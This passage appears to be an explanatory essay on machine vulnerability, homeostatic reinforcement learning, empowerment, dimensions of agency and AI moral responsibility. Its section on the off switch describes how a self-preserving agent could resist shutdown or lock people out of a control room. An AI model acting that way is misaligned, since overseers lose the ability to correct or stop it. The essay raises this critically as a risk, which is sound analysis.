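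In an early test of the idea, using only software, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. At regular intervals, such as every hundred images, the network could "eat" a digit or leave it. Eating a digit from 5 to 9 raised the network's learning rate, which sets how much it changes after each example, and eating one from 0 to 4 lowered it. To decide, the network estimated how well it would do on recent images with the new learning rate and with the old one, and chose the rate with the better estimate.

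The researchers then kept swapping the labels of pairs of digits, so that a zero might count as a nine. When they made no swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. When they made a swap every hundred images, its performance fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept learning. But they did not compare the self-regulating network with standard methods for adjusting learning rates, so we can't tell whether vulnerability is a good way to get this flexibility.

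The network may also have been less vulnerable than Man and colleagues suggest. They say that misreading a digit could lead it to harm its own ability to learn. In their published pseudocode, however, the learning rate moves in the direction the network predicted even if it has misread the digit, so the mistake would not cause that harm.

### What vulnerability means

Damasio later joined a larger group that tried to define the conditions under which an agent has something to lose. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) start from an ordinary agent, which has sensors, actuators (the parts that act, such as motors) and a policy for choosing what to do. In most simulations, nothing that happens in the simulated world can break these parts. An embodied agent, such as a battery-powered robot that waters plants in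 a greenhouse, has parts that belong to the world it acts in, so events there can break them.

| Term | Meaning | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The world can change the agent's sensors, actuators or policy | Damp air clouds the camera |
| Terminal state | A state the agent cannot leave, whatever it does | The battery is flat and the charger is ten metres away |
| Integrity | The ability to avoid terminal states with its present sensors, actuators and policy | The robot can still reach the charger |
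| Health | The probability of keeping that ability for a given period | The robot has a 95 per cent chance of getting through the week |
| Vulnerability | How far changes in the sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely | With a clouded camera, the robot often misses the charger |

An agent can lose its integrity while it is still running. A robot that is ten metres from its charger with only enough power to travel five has already lost it, because nothing it does will get it there. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that pleasant and unpleasant states derive from changes in how well an agent expects to keep its integrity. If it expects its prospects to get worse and can't immediately prevent this, it is under stress, which signals that it should revise its policy or its model of the world.

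None of the five terms in the table implies that the agent cares what happens to it. Road salt can corrode a driverless car's brakes and make a fatal crash more likely, so the car is sensitive and vulnerable. But its software may have no information about the brakes and do nothing to protect them. For its condition to matter in its decisions, the car also needs something that makes it act to stay in good condition.

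### Reward as the reduction of a need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning provides such a drive. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, wanted to explain where an animal's rewards come from, and proposed that an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its ideal state, or set point. Let *H*ₜ be the state of the body at time *t*, and let the drive *D*(*H*ₜ) be its distance from the set point. The reward is then

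*r* = *D*(*H*ₜ) − *D*(*H*ₜ₊₁)

Suppose an animal's energy level is 60 and its set point is 100, so its drive is 40. A meal raises its energy to 85, which reduces the drive to 15, and the reward is 40 − 15 = 25. Another meal of the same size would raise its energy to 110, which is 10 above the set point, so the reward would be only 15 − 10 = 5. A third would give a reward of −25, which is a punishment. If drive were simply the distance from the set point, the first meal would also give a reward of 25 to an animal whose energy was 30. Keramati and Gutkin therefore give large deviations extra weight, so that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

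The animal also has to value early rewards more than late ones. Suppose it can go straight from 60 to 85, or can first fall to 10 and then rise to 85. Both routes earn 25 in total (the detour earns −50 + 75), but the detour brings the animal close to starvation. If a reward one step later counts for only 90 per cent as much, the detour is worth 17.5 and the animal should avoid it. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with such discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point over time.

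Their theory also explains how animals learn to prepare for a change in their bodies. In one experiment, animals received a warning cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had prepared for a drop. A simulated agent with the reward described above learned the same response.

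### Empowerment

A drive to stay near a set point does not prepare an agent for dangers it has never met. Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore use empowerment, a measure of how much an agent could affect its own future. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is, even with no bottle to open, because having more options is generally useful.

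Empowerment is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will sense later:

*E* = max *I*(*A*ₜ ; *S*ₜ₊₁)

Here *A*ₜ is the action, *S*ₜ₊₁ is what the agent senses next, and *I* is how much information one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach four places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and one that can reach two has 1 bit. In a terminal state every action leads to the same result, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

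Differences in outcome that are due only to chance do not count towards empowerment. A gambler choosing between four identical fruit machines may see many different outcomes, but has no empowerment because the choice does not affect the odds.

Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. This is reasonable for a robot with a flat battery, but empowerment measures what an agent can do, not what it stands to lose. A conscious patient who is completely paralysed has almost no empowerment but still has a great deal at stake.

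### From vulnerability to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that vulnerable machines could come to care about others, in roughly these steps:

1. A vulnerable agent has to maintain itself in order to last.
2. To last a long time in an unpredictable world, it has to keep its options open, so it will seek empowerment.
3. Other agents can increase or reduce its options, so it has reason to help those on whom it depends.
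4. It comes to treat reliable partners as part of itself, and cares for them as it cares for itself.

Vulnerability gives an agent a reason to maintain itself only if the agent already aims to survive. Animals evolved behaviour that serves this aim because those without it tended to die out. An engineer has to build this aim into a machine or set up a similar selection process.

Keeping options open is also only one way to survive. A young barnacle glues itself to a rock for life and gives up most of its options, yet barnacles have survived for a very long time. The argument is more plausible for a robot in a disaster zone, which can't know in advance which of its abilities it will need.

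Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) directly tested the claim that empowerment leads to cooperation in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. Each could turn itself at the hinge and acted to gain as much control as possible over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one down. When they were about equally strong, both could get upright, though each generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated the other.

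In this simple world, equally strong agents could cooperate, but stronger agents dominated weaker ones. That is not encouraging if the agents are a powerful machine and a person. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that domination often backfires in the long run because it destroys possibilities that both sides could have used. It is likely to backfire when each side needs the other, but a sufficiently capable machine might not need people.

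Shah and colleagues also had one pendulum maximise the other's empowerment, which let the other get upright in cases where it was too weak to do so alone. This is real help, but the researchers had made helping the objective. Even an agent with this objective would not always do what a caring person does. A parent takes a knife from a toddler even though this reduces the child's options.

### Useful to me, or important to me?

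Even if an agent benefits from cooperation, it may value its partners only for their usefulness, which is different from caring about them. A farmer may look after his tractor very well and still sell it when a better one comes along. Christov-Moore and colleagues try to explain how usefulness could lead to care with an argument about the self. Agents control even their own bodies imperfectly, so control alone can't determine what belongs to the self. They suggest that it also depends on what an agent can predict and coordinate with. A reliable partner can then become part of the self, and the agent will protect the partner as it protects its own arm.

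This may help explain why people warm so quickly to others who move in time with them. But reliability is a poor guide to who needs care. Christov-Moore and colleagues want robots that can look after old people, and a man with dementia may be unpredictable, uncoordinated and of no use to the robot. On their account, he would be among the first people the robot left out of its extended self. Even if the robot included him, he would not be entirely safe, because it might sacrifice part of itself to survive, as a climber may cut off a trapped arm.

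Defenders have a better reply. A motive can begin as a means to something else and persist after it stops serving that purpose, as in Gordon Allport's example of a former sailor who still longs for the sea. Natural selection favoured parents whose children survived, but parents love their children, not the spread of their genes. A machine that first helped people for its own benefit might likewise come to care about them, but this would depend on how it learned. An agent that recalculated its long-term options at every step would drop a partner who had become a burden.

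In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether agents with needs would help each other. They based their simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent could reach food and its partner could not. The agent with food could eat it or pass it to its partner, and the run ended if either went hungry for too long. The agent earned reward by reducing its own drive.

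It did not learn to share, even when it could observe how hungry its partner was. The researchers then added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

*D* = *D*(self) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

With this change, the agent learned to feed its partner. In a second version, it had to carry the food across a small grid. The set point for energy was 0, the drive was the square of the distance from it, and a meal added 0.1. Suppose the agent's energy is −0.2 and its partner's is −0.6. If the agent eats, its own drive falls from 0.04 to 0.01, a gain of 0.03. If it passes the food, the partner's drive falls from 0.36 to 0.25. The agent would gain nothing from this without the added term, but with it the agent gains half of that reduction, 0.055, which is more than it gains by eating.

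Yoshida and Man also had agents infer a partner's energy from outward signs. Each agent learned to read these signs by comparing its own signs with its own energy. On the grid, pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent only observed its partner's need, compared with about 2,100 to 2,800 when that need also affected the agent's drive.

The results of these experiments count against the idea that vulnerability alone produces care, although Christov-Moore and colleagues cite them in support of their view. The agent's own survival depended on its partner, because the run ended if the partner starved, but the agent still let it starve. The agent helped only after the researchers had added the partner's need to its drive.

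The experiments did not fairly test a very long-sighted agent, though. The agent was rewarded only for changes in its drive and received no extra penalty when the run ended. In a third version, two agents moved about freely, and either could have an accident that left it helpless until the other fed it. Each had a selfish reason to keep its rescuer alive, yet they again failed to help unless the researchers linked their drives. However, each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and rewards lost 1 per cent of their value with every step of delay, so being rescued 1,000 steps later would have counted for less than a ten-thousandth as much as being rescued at once. Agents that looked further ahead might have learned to help each other, although they would have done so to secure their own rescue later.

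They also cite the maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. An agent following this principle has no reward and acts to go through as many different future actions and states as it can. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains that food is then a means of continuing to live and explore. Mylonas (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found that such agents switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and their beliefs about their surroundings.

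In one simulation, an agent of this kind gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move about more. Nobody had told it to help, but it was trying to vary the pet's states as well as its own. As in Yoshida and Man's experiments, what the agent was maximising already included the other's situation.

### A need or a setting?

On the grid, the "energy level" of Yoshida and Man's agents was a number that fell by 0.003 at each step. When it fell too low, the run ended and another began. The program would have run in the same way if the researchers had called the number a score. Man and colleagues had similarly criticised earlier work, in which designers told a system to keep some arbitrary value within a range and labelled the value "homeostatic".

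The difficulty goes back to the beginnings of the field. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* describes British cyberneticist William Ross Ashby's homeostat, a device that responded to disturbances by adjusting its own settings until it was stable again, though hardly anyone supposes that it cared about being stable.

More sophisticated behaviour does not settle whether anything is at stake for a machine. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, agency begins when a system selects, orders and revises its behaviour around an aim. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent arguably did this when it learned to prepare for a chill. But a thermostat that used the weather forecast would also prepare for cold nights, even though the cold wouldn't hurt it.

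One way to tell a need from a setting is to change the target value. If a householder lowers the thermostat from 20 degrees to 15, the thermostat works as well as before. If an engineer changes the greenhouse robot's target charge to zero, the robot will let its battery run down and stop working, because it needs power whatever the target is.

Having a need is not enough for something to be at stake for a machine, since even a torch needs power. A stronger candidate would depend on its own condition and have a drive that tracks this condition and guides its behaviour. Man and Damasio's soft robot would have both. Enactivists would still object that the robot does not produce its own parts, as a cell does through autopoiesis, and that patching its skin is only a small step towards doing so.

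Damasio would also ask whether the robot had homeostatic feelings such as hunger or pain. Some philosophers think emotion does not always require feeling. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, argues that anger is essentially a judgment, so a machine with no body and no feelings could be angry if it could make the right kind of judgment. But Vaidya classes sympathy, empathy and compassion as essentially feelings. On this view, an unfeeling machine could be angry about the neglect of an old man but could not feel compassion for him. Yoshida and Man call the term they added to the agent's drive "affective empathy". Adding it led the agent to feed its partner, but the experiment gives no evidence that the agent felt anything.

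### The off switch

A machine that strives to keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off. This follows almost directly from the mathematics, since a machine that is off can do nothing, so it has zero empowerment. Its owner may intend to switch it on again, but Christov-Moore and colleagues define a terminal state by what is possible in the agent's own model of the world, so an agent whose model does not include a restart will treat being off as death. Engineers could teach it to expect a restart, but that would not help when people most need the off switch, which is when they have decided that the machine is dangerous and do not mean to start it again.

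Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They add that a vulnerable agent may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. They also expect an agent that has learned about irreversible losses to avoid drastic gambles. Such caution would be valuable, but the agent would be protecting its own options. Permanent shutdown would end those options, and locking people out of a control room might preserve them.

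Man and Damasio's solution was to give robots empathy as well as self-interest. They suggested two rules, quoted in Science News: "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Empathy might well stop a robot from hurting someone, but it is less clear that it would make the robot accept being switched off, since the person switching it off may feel no distress for the robot to share. A robot that cared about an old man might even resist for his sake, as a nurse might refuse to leave a patient.

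We could also follow Shea's suggestion and keep building tools instead of machines with needs. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also calls for restraint, but doubts that AI agents have the mental states that genuine agency requires. So a person can oppose giving machines more autonomy without believing that they already have purposes.

The practical case for building machines with needs is largely that needs would make them more flexible. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect that agents working alone for hours or days in open-ended settings will probably have to be more sensitive, and so more vulnerable. Language-model agents weaken this argument because they already work on software for hours with nothing of their own at risk. However, a robot in a collapsed building may face surprises that a coding agent does not. In the experiment with digits, the vulnerable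 network had a clear advantage only when the labels changed very often.

If engineers built such a machine, they would also take on a new obligation. Leaving an ordinary robot in a cupboard with a flat battery does not wrong it, but it might wrong a robot for which running out of power was bad.

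## Does human agency differ from AI agency in kind or in degree?

A machine with needs would be more like an animal than the coding agent is. It might have more of what the coding agent already has, or something the coding agent lacks altogether. The same question arises about people and current AI agents.

Those who see a difference in degree think humans and machines have the same features to different extents. Those who see a difference in kind may mean that one side wholly lacks something the other has, or that the two have different natures even where they behave alike. For example, a whale and a shark are both large, streamlined and good at swimming, but the whale is a mammal and the shark is a fish. Comparing their lengths and speeds would not reveal this difference.

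Human agency could differ from AI agency in both degree and kind, because a difference in degree can bring about a difference in kind. Water, for example, freezes when it cools from 1 °C to −1 °C.

Both views had supporters at the IVADO symposium. Facal reports that Clémence Bergerot thought AI systems have agency-like capacities to varying degrees. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre claimed that people assign AI agents their goals. This suggests a difference in kind, because it implies that these systems wholly lack self-direction, one of his three dimensions of agency.

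### Agency as a profile

Most recent defenders of degrees do not use a single scale. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five:

- **Goal-directedness.** The system aims for certain states in many different situations and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. A chess engine qualifies. A pocket calculator does not, because there is no state that it keeps seeking.
- **Autonomy.** The system starts its own behaviour, and relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer or its genes supplied.
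- **Efficacy.** The system affects the world directly, without needing someone else to act on its output.
- **Planning.** The system makes decisions that depend on one another, over a long period, to reach a goal.
- **Acting for reasons.** The system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or reject them. Dung calls this "intentionality", but he means more than being about something.

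Each dimension has lower and higher levels. For goal-directedness, Dung refers to a kind of experiment from animal psychology. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar, and researchers then make the sugar disgusting to it. If the rat stops pressing before getting any more sugar from the lever, it had been pressing for the outcome. If it carries on, it was pressing only out of habit. Dung counts both as goal-directed but ranks habit at the lower level.

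A system's profile is its set of scores. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the scores of systems *A* and *B* on dimension *i*, Dung's rule for comparing them is that

*A* has more agency than *B* if *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ on every dimension and *a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ on at least one.

If *A* plans better but *B* affects the world more directly, neither has more agency overall.

Chai and Railton list seven capacities, all of which a woman might use in getting to work. She sees dark clouds and knows that she could cycle or take the bus (representation). She wants to arrive dry (goal-directedness), judges that the bus is more likely to keep her dry (expectation) and chooses it (decision-making). She leaves in time for the 8:10 bus and checks the clock as she goes (planning and self-monitoring). The bus is late, so she trusts the timetable less in future (learning). She does all this without anyone directing her (autonomy).

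Chai and Railton place a motion-sensitive light switch at the bottom of the scale of agency because it only has a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva ranks somewhat higher. It has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a coral reef. A grain of sand might follow the same path through the water, but only because the current carried it.

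In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook combines properties that philosophers, biologists, social scientists, psychologists and AI researchers have linked to agency into eight dimensions. He rates a video recommendation system high on goal-directedness, because training adjusted the whole system to increase the time users spend watching, but very low on embodiment and on reflecting about its goals. Crook argues that this pattern of scores differs from those of a human, a bacterium and an industrial robot, and that the difference is not just in the overall level.

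Crook thinks the unusual shape of a recommender's agency is itself a danger. People recognise agents largely by signs such as a body and self-propelled movement. A recommender has neither, so someone who means to go to bed early may not notice that they are up against something very good at keeping them watching. Crook's scores are rough estimates, as he says, but his argument depends only on the contrast between them.

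### Four profiles compared

The ratings below compare the larva, a robot vacuum cleaner, a coding agent of late 2026 and an adult human. They are rough judgments based on Dung's definitions, not measurements, and neither Dung nor Chai and Railton make this comparison themselves.

| Dimension | Sponge larva | Robot vacuum cleaner | AI coding agent | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Low: it seeks light and a place to settle, but by fixed responses | Low: it cleans whenever dust builds up, also by fixed rules | High: it compares ways of getting a result and switches when one fails | High: people can drop an action once they no longer want its result |
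| Autonomy | Low: it starts moving by itself, but relies on inborn responses | Low: it starts itself and learns a map, but only for one job | Moderate: it works alone for hours, but a person usually starts it, and its model normally stays fixed | High: people start their own projects and learn all their lives |
| Efficacy | High in its small world: it swims and anchors itself without help | Moderate: it cleans floors, but people have to empty it and free it from cables | High in software, low outside it: it edits files and runs programs directly, but has no body | High: people act on the physical world and on one another |
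| Planning | None: it only reacts | Very low: it can use its map to choose a route, but engineers built in the rules for doing so | High on well-defined tasks: it can finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more | High: people save for a pension or train for a career |
| Acting for reasons | None: it has no beliefs to reflect on | None: it cannot assess its own rules | Disputed: it can state, assess and revise reasons, but they may not be what guides it | High, although people sometimes misreport their reasons |

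Under Dung's rule, neither the larva nor the vacuum cleaner has more agency than the other, because the larva needs less help but the vacuum cleaner uses a map to some extent. The human has more agency than the coding agent because the human's rating is at least as high in every row.

Whether a human or an AI agent has more agency overall depends on how finely one divides agency into dimensions. A coding agent can plan a change across ten thousand files faster than any programmer, while a programmer is better at planning how to bring up a child. If these counted as two dimensions instead of one called "planning", each would lead on one of them and neither would have more agency overall.

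The coding agent's column would also have looked very different a few years ago. In 2024 Dung wrote that a language model on its own lacks even minimal efficacy, because it only produces text for a person to use. Engineers changed that by connecting models to tools. Chai and Railton describe coding agents as among the most commercially mature AI agents, whereas robots still struggle to handle objects and navigate.

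### Is there one essential property?

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, draws a sharper line by arguing that a single property makes something an agent, namely the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. A chess player uses such a model when she leaves a pawn alone because she sees that taking it would lose her the queen.

A functional kind is a category whose members do the same job, whatever they consist of. Clocks are an example, since some have springs and others have quartz crystals. Davoody Beni calls the essential property "super-explanatory", which suggests that it should explain why the other features of agents tend to occur together. It could explain several of Dung's dimensions, because an agent with a model of the results of its actions can plan several steps ahead, and can stop pressing a lever for sugar as soon as it no longer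 wants the sugar.

*Discovering Agents* gives a related definition, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that its signal for more heat turns the heating off. The thermostat will keep sending that signal in a cold room, so by itself it does not qualify as an agent. This definition is less demanding than Davoody Beni's, because a system could meet it by adapting slowly through trial and error, without modelling an outcome in advance.

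The coding agent seems to pass both tests. If its instructions say that a command which normally deletes files now only hides them, it can use another command to delete them. It may also copy a database before changing it. The copy is useful only if the change goes wrong, so making one is evidence that the agent takes account of an outcome that may never happen. A sceptic could answer that the model has merely learned this habit from programmers, who often make such copies. To test this, researchers could give the agent an unfamiliar system in which copying destroys the data, and see whether it still makes a copy.

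If the agent passes, then on Davoody Beni's account it belongs to the same functional kind as a person. Agents would differ in kind from everything else, but people and AI agents would both count as agents. They could still differ in degree, since a person can imagine the outcomes of marrying or emigrating as well as those of editing a file.

The account is less convincing for simple cases. The sponge larva presumably models nothing, so it would not be an agent, while a vacuum cleaner that compares two routes before setting off might be one. Enactivists, who see living things as the clearest agents, would take this as proof that Davoody Beni has chosen the wrong property. Davoody Beni intends the definition to be flexible and inclusive, so perhaps some simpler kind of anticipation would count. But the more kinds it includes, the less sharply it distinguishes agents from non-agents.

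Chai and Railton also call their seven capacities a "functional kind", without making any one of them essential. They emphasize that the capacities work together. For example, learning consists of correcting expectations, so a system without expectations could not be surprised or learn in this way. A category like this can have clear members and still allow differences of degree.

However, humans and AI agents could belong to the same functional kind and still differ at a deeper level. Whales and sharks are both swimmers, for example, but only whales are mammals.

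### Is agency a natural kind at all?

Some critics doubt that agency marks any real division in the world. Gold is a natural kind because every atom of it has 79 protons, which explains why gold behaves the same way everywhere. "Weed" is not a natural kind because it depends on what people want from the land, so a dandelion is a weed in a lawn but a crop on a salad farm.

The critics think "agent" is more like "weed", a label people apply because it is useful. Human behaviour comes from a mixture of habits, impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, which often conflict. People call one another agents because this helps them predict how others will behave. A language model's behaviour comes from a different mixture of processes, so calling it an agent may help people predict what it will do in some situations and mislead them in others. On this view, "How much agency does it have?" is shorthand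 for many separate questions about how a system makes decisions.

The critics also warn against assuming that all agents develop toward an ideal agent with one consistent set of goals. A person who cannot rank being a good writer against being a good lawyer is not necessarily a defective version of someone who can. If the critics are right, we cannot assume that an AI agent will become more single-minded as it becomes more capable.

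The comparison with weeds may go too far. Wings evolved separately in insects, birds and bats because flying is useful, and "winged animal" is not an arbitrary category. Evolution and reinforcement learning both favour systems that reliably get certain results, so it would not be surprising if they produced some of the same abilities, whatever people choose to call them.

Even if the critics are right, people and AI agents could still differ in kind. Dandelions and moss can both be weeds, but they are very different kinds of plant. The critics would have shown only that the word "agency" does not mark the important difference, which might be that people are alive or conscious and AI agents are not.

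### Can anyone measure agency?

All these accounts look for agency in the individual human or machine. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that this is a mistake because agency depends on how people treat one another. They quote the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn's 2001 statement that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". She recommended studying how agency works in particular times and places instead of asking who has more or less of it.

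Sociologists use the term commensuration for turning differences in quality into differences in amount. A school does this if it marks an essay and a high jump out of 100 and adds up the marks. The total does not correspond to anything that a pupil did. Timaite and Castelle think that AI researchers make a similar mistake when they describe systems as increasingly agentic.

Timaite and Castelle also think such descriptions leave out half of the subject. They adopt an account by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, in which agency has two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that rights and duties apply to it. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions from AI research in the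 1990s. All six included control and composition, but only one included any part of accountability, namely obligations to other agents.

Gift-giving illustrates what AI agents lack. Someone whose neighbour helps them move house will feel they owe the neighbour something, and may be ashamed if they never repay it. Timaite and Castelle ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect it to reciprocate as a person would. They suggest that this sounds absurd at present because AI agents do not take part in the relationships that give gifts their meaning.

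The objection to commensuration applies strongly to any single score for agency. A company that called its new model 20 per cent more agentic would have to explain how it had weighed planning against autonomy, and no weighting is obviously right. Dung's profiles largely avoid this problem because they don't add the dimensions together, and his rule ranks one system above another only when no weighing is necessary. But each dimension combines several abilities, so the problem can recur within a single dimension, as it did for planning.

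The claim that agency depends on how people treat one another is harder to accept. Harry Frankfurt's spider moves its own legs when it walks across a table, even if nobody is in the room. A driver who shouts at a car for not starting treats it as answerable, but this does not make the car an agent. Timaite and Castelle could reply that one angry driver is not enough, because they ask whether a community consistently holds something to account. That question is important, but it concerns a system's standing among people, not what the system can do by itself.

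Standing can also differ in kind where abilities differ only in degree. In many countries, people gain the right to vote at eighteen, although that birthday barely changes their judgment. A community could draw a similar line between people and AI agents even if their abilities formed a continuous range.

### What a profile can hide

A score of zero on one dimension of agency does not always mark a difference in kind. Language models scored zero on efficacy until engineers connected them to tools, which did not require a new kind of model. Dung also considers people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes. On his account they lack efficacy but are still agents, and hardly anyone would say that their illness had given them a different nature.

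A zero on goal-directedness is much more serious. Dung imagines a robot that chooses all its movements at random. It can start moving and knock things over without help, but he doubts that this counts toward agency, because the robot isn't trying to achieve anything. He concludes that a system without even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. His own account therefore contains a difference in kind between systems with goals and systems without them.

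Whether the coding agent counts as an agent at all depends on what it takes to have a goal. Dung follows Dennett, so it is enough if attributing goals to the system helps to predict its behaviour, and the coding agent easily passes that test. Someone who thinks that a genuine goal must be the agent's own, or must serve a body that keeps itself alive, could accept everything in the table about how the coding agent behaves and still give it a zero in the top row. By Dung's rule, it would then not be an agent. The table cannot settle this disagreement, because its "high" rating is based on Dennett's test.

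Dung's list leaves out being alive and having experiences, which are what people disagree about. He omitted them deliberately because he wanted an account that could apply to beings with different origins and materials, and he assumed from the start that an artificial agent is at least conceivable. This is a sensible way to compare many different systems, but it means the list cannot provide evidence that life and experience don't matter.

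Adding a row would not be enough either. Crook does include embodiment, and gives the video recommender a very low score for it. An enactivist and a functionalist could agree on every score and still interpret this one differently. The enactivist would see it as a reason to deny that the recommender is an agent, whereas the functionalist would see it as one weakness among several strengths.

Another problem, which Figà-Talamanca raises in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, is that a list of features may fit something that is only part of an agent. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that an artificial system is an agent if it interacts with its environment, can act without outside control and adapts its behaviour. Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's arm meets all three conditions. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. When an octopus brings food to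 its mouth, the arm's own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. But we can make sense of the arm's movements only as part of what the whole octopus is doing, such as feeding.

He thinks the same is true of AI systems, and that their behaviour makes sense only in relation to their users or the larger organisation around them. This fits the coding agent fairly well, since nobody could explain why it was fixing dates without mentioning the developer. But a soldier's defence of a bridge may also make sense only as part of a general's plan, and the soldier is still an agent. His comparison also fits poorly with the attack on Hugging Face, which no user or developer had wanted. So Figà-Talamanca has good reason to say that meeting the three conditions is not enough, but he has not shown that an AI agent is more like an arm than a soldier.

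Anyone arguing that people and AI agents differ only in degree must therefore take each thing that AI agents are supposed to lack and show either that they have some of it or that agency does not require it. It is not enough that both have scores on the same scales. A difference in kind also need not be permanent. Shea thinks that AI systems do not yet have purposes of their own but could begin to develop them. If so, AI agents might gradually acquire something that they now lack entirely.

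## Could an AI agent be morally responsible for what it does?

People and spiders can both act, but we blame only people for what they do. So even if an AI agent has agency, it may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

Suppose a city council uses an AI agent to decide on emergency heating grants. In January an 81-year-old woman's boiler breaks, and she applies for a grant. The council requires proof of income, which she has forgotten to enclose, but its rules also require the agent to pay first and check later if someone's health is at risk. The agent refuses her application. She spends nine days in a cold flat and ends up in hospital.

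### Harm, wrongdoing and blame

The refusal harmed her, but a falling tree that cut off her electricity might harm her too. The refusal was also wrong, because it broke the council's rules and denied her help she was entitled to. But someone can do the wrong thing without deserving blame. If a human clerk had refused because a colleague had removed the page about health from the clerk's copy of the rules, the decision would still have been wrong, but it would be unfair to blame the clerk. People can also deserve blame without doing any harm, like a drunk driver who happens to get home without hitting anyone.

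Philosophers usually hold that a person must have control, understanding and answerability to deserve blame. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, illustrates control with a man injected with a drug that makes him helplessly angry. The man has not freely chosen what he does in his rage.

Himma divides understanding into several abilities. To understand that it should pay, the council's agent would need concepts such as "wrong" and "obligatory", and a grasp of basic principles, such as the principle that it is wrong to harm people without good reason. It would also have to notice that such a principle is relevant to a broken boiler in January, and then apply it correctly. Answerability means that others can ask you to justify what you did, and can expect you to defend it or admit that you were wrong.

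Philosophers worked out these conditions for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), they usually had in mind actions with clear and direct consequences. The heating grant is such a case, which makes it easier to consider the agent's responsibility before that of everyone else involved.

### List's three conditions for free will

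The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that AI systems could have the kind of control that responsibility requires. Sceptics often define free will as something no physical system could have, such as the power to break the laws of nature. List starts instead from what a judge looks for when distinguishing a planned crime from harm caused by a sleepwalker. In his view, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

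- **Intentional agency.** It can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List decides whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good reason to describe it as meeting them when we explain its behaviour. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, except that List treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency rather than as what makes the system an agent.

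The second condition seems to rule out most computer programs, because a program that can produce only one result never faces a choice. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. The exact state of every circuit may determine what the agent does next, but many circuit states are compatible with the same beliefs and goals, and some may lead to approval and others to refusal. He takes the same view of people. The complete state of a voter's brain may determine how she votes, yet political scientists still explain her vote as a choice between parties. A choice can also be predictable. List still chooses a non-alcoholic drink even though his friends know he will order one.

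One could object that this only shows that a rough description leaves out whatever determines what happens. Someone who knows only the air pressure can't tell whether it will rain, but that doesn't mean the weather has a choice. List can answer that the weather fails his first condition, because nobody needs beliefs and goals to explain it. But then his account depends mostly on that condition, which is hard to apply.

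For example, List denies that a chess computer has free will, because we can describe it without mentioning choice, as a fixed rule that maps each position to the next. In principle, we could also describe a language model as a rule that maps each text and a random number to the next piece of text. List treats a complex AI system differently because nobody could, in practice, use such a description to explain what the system does. But hardly anyone could use one to explain the moves of a strong chess program either, and Dennett made chess programs a standard example of the intentional stance. The boundary between the two kinds of system is therefore blurred, which List may not mind, since he thinks free will can come in degrees.

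List thinks that moral responsibility requires an ability to think in moral terms as well as free will. He thinks that great apes plausibly have free will, but that this alone would not make them morally responsible.

### Keshet on commitment

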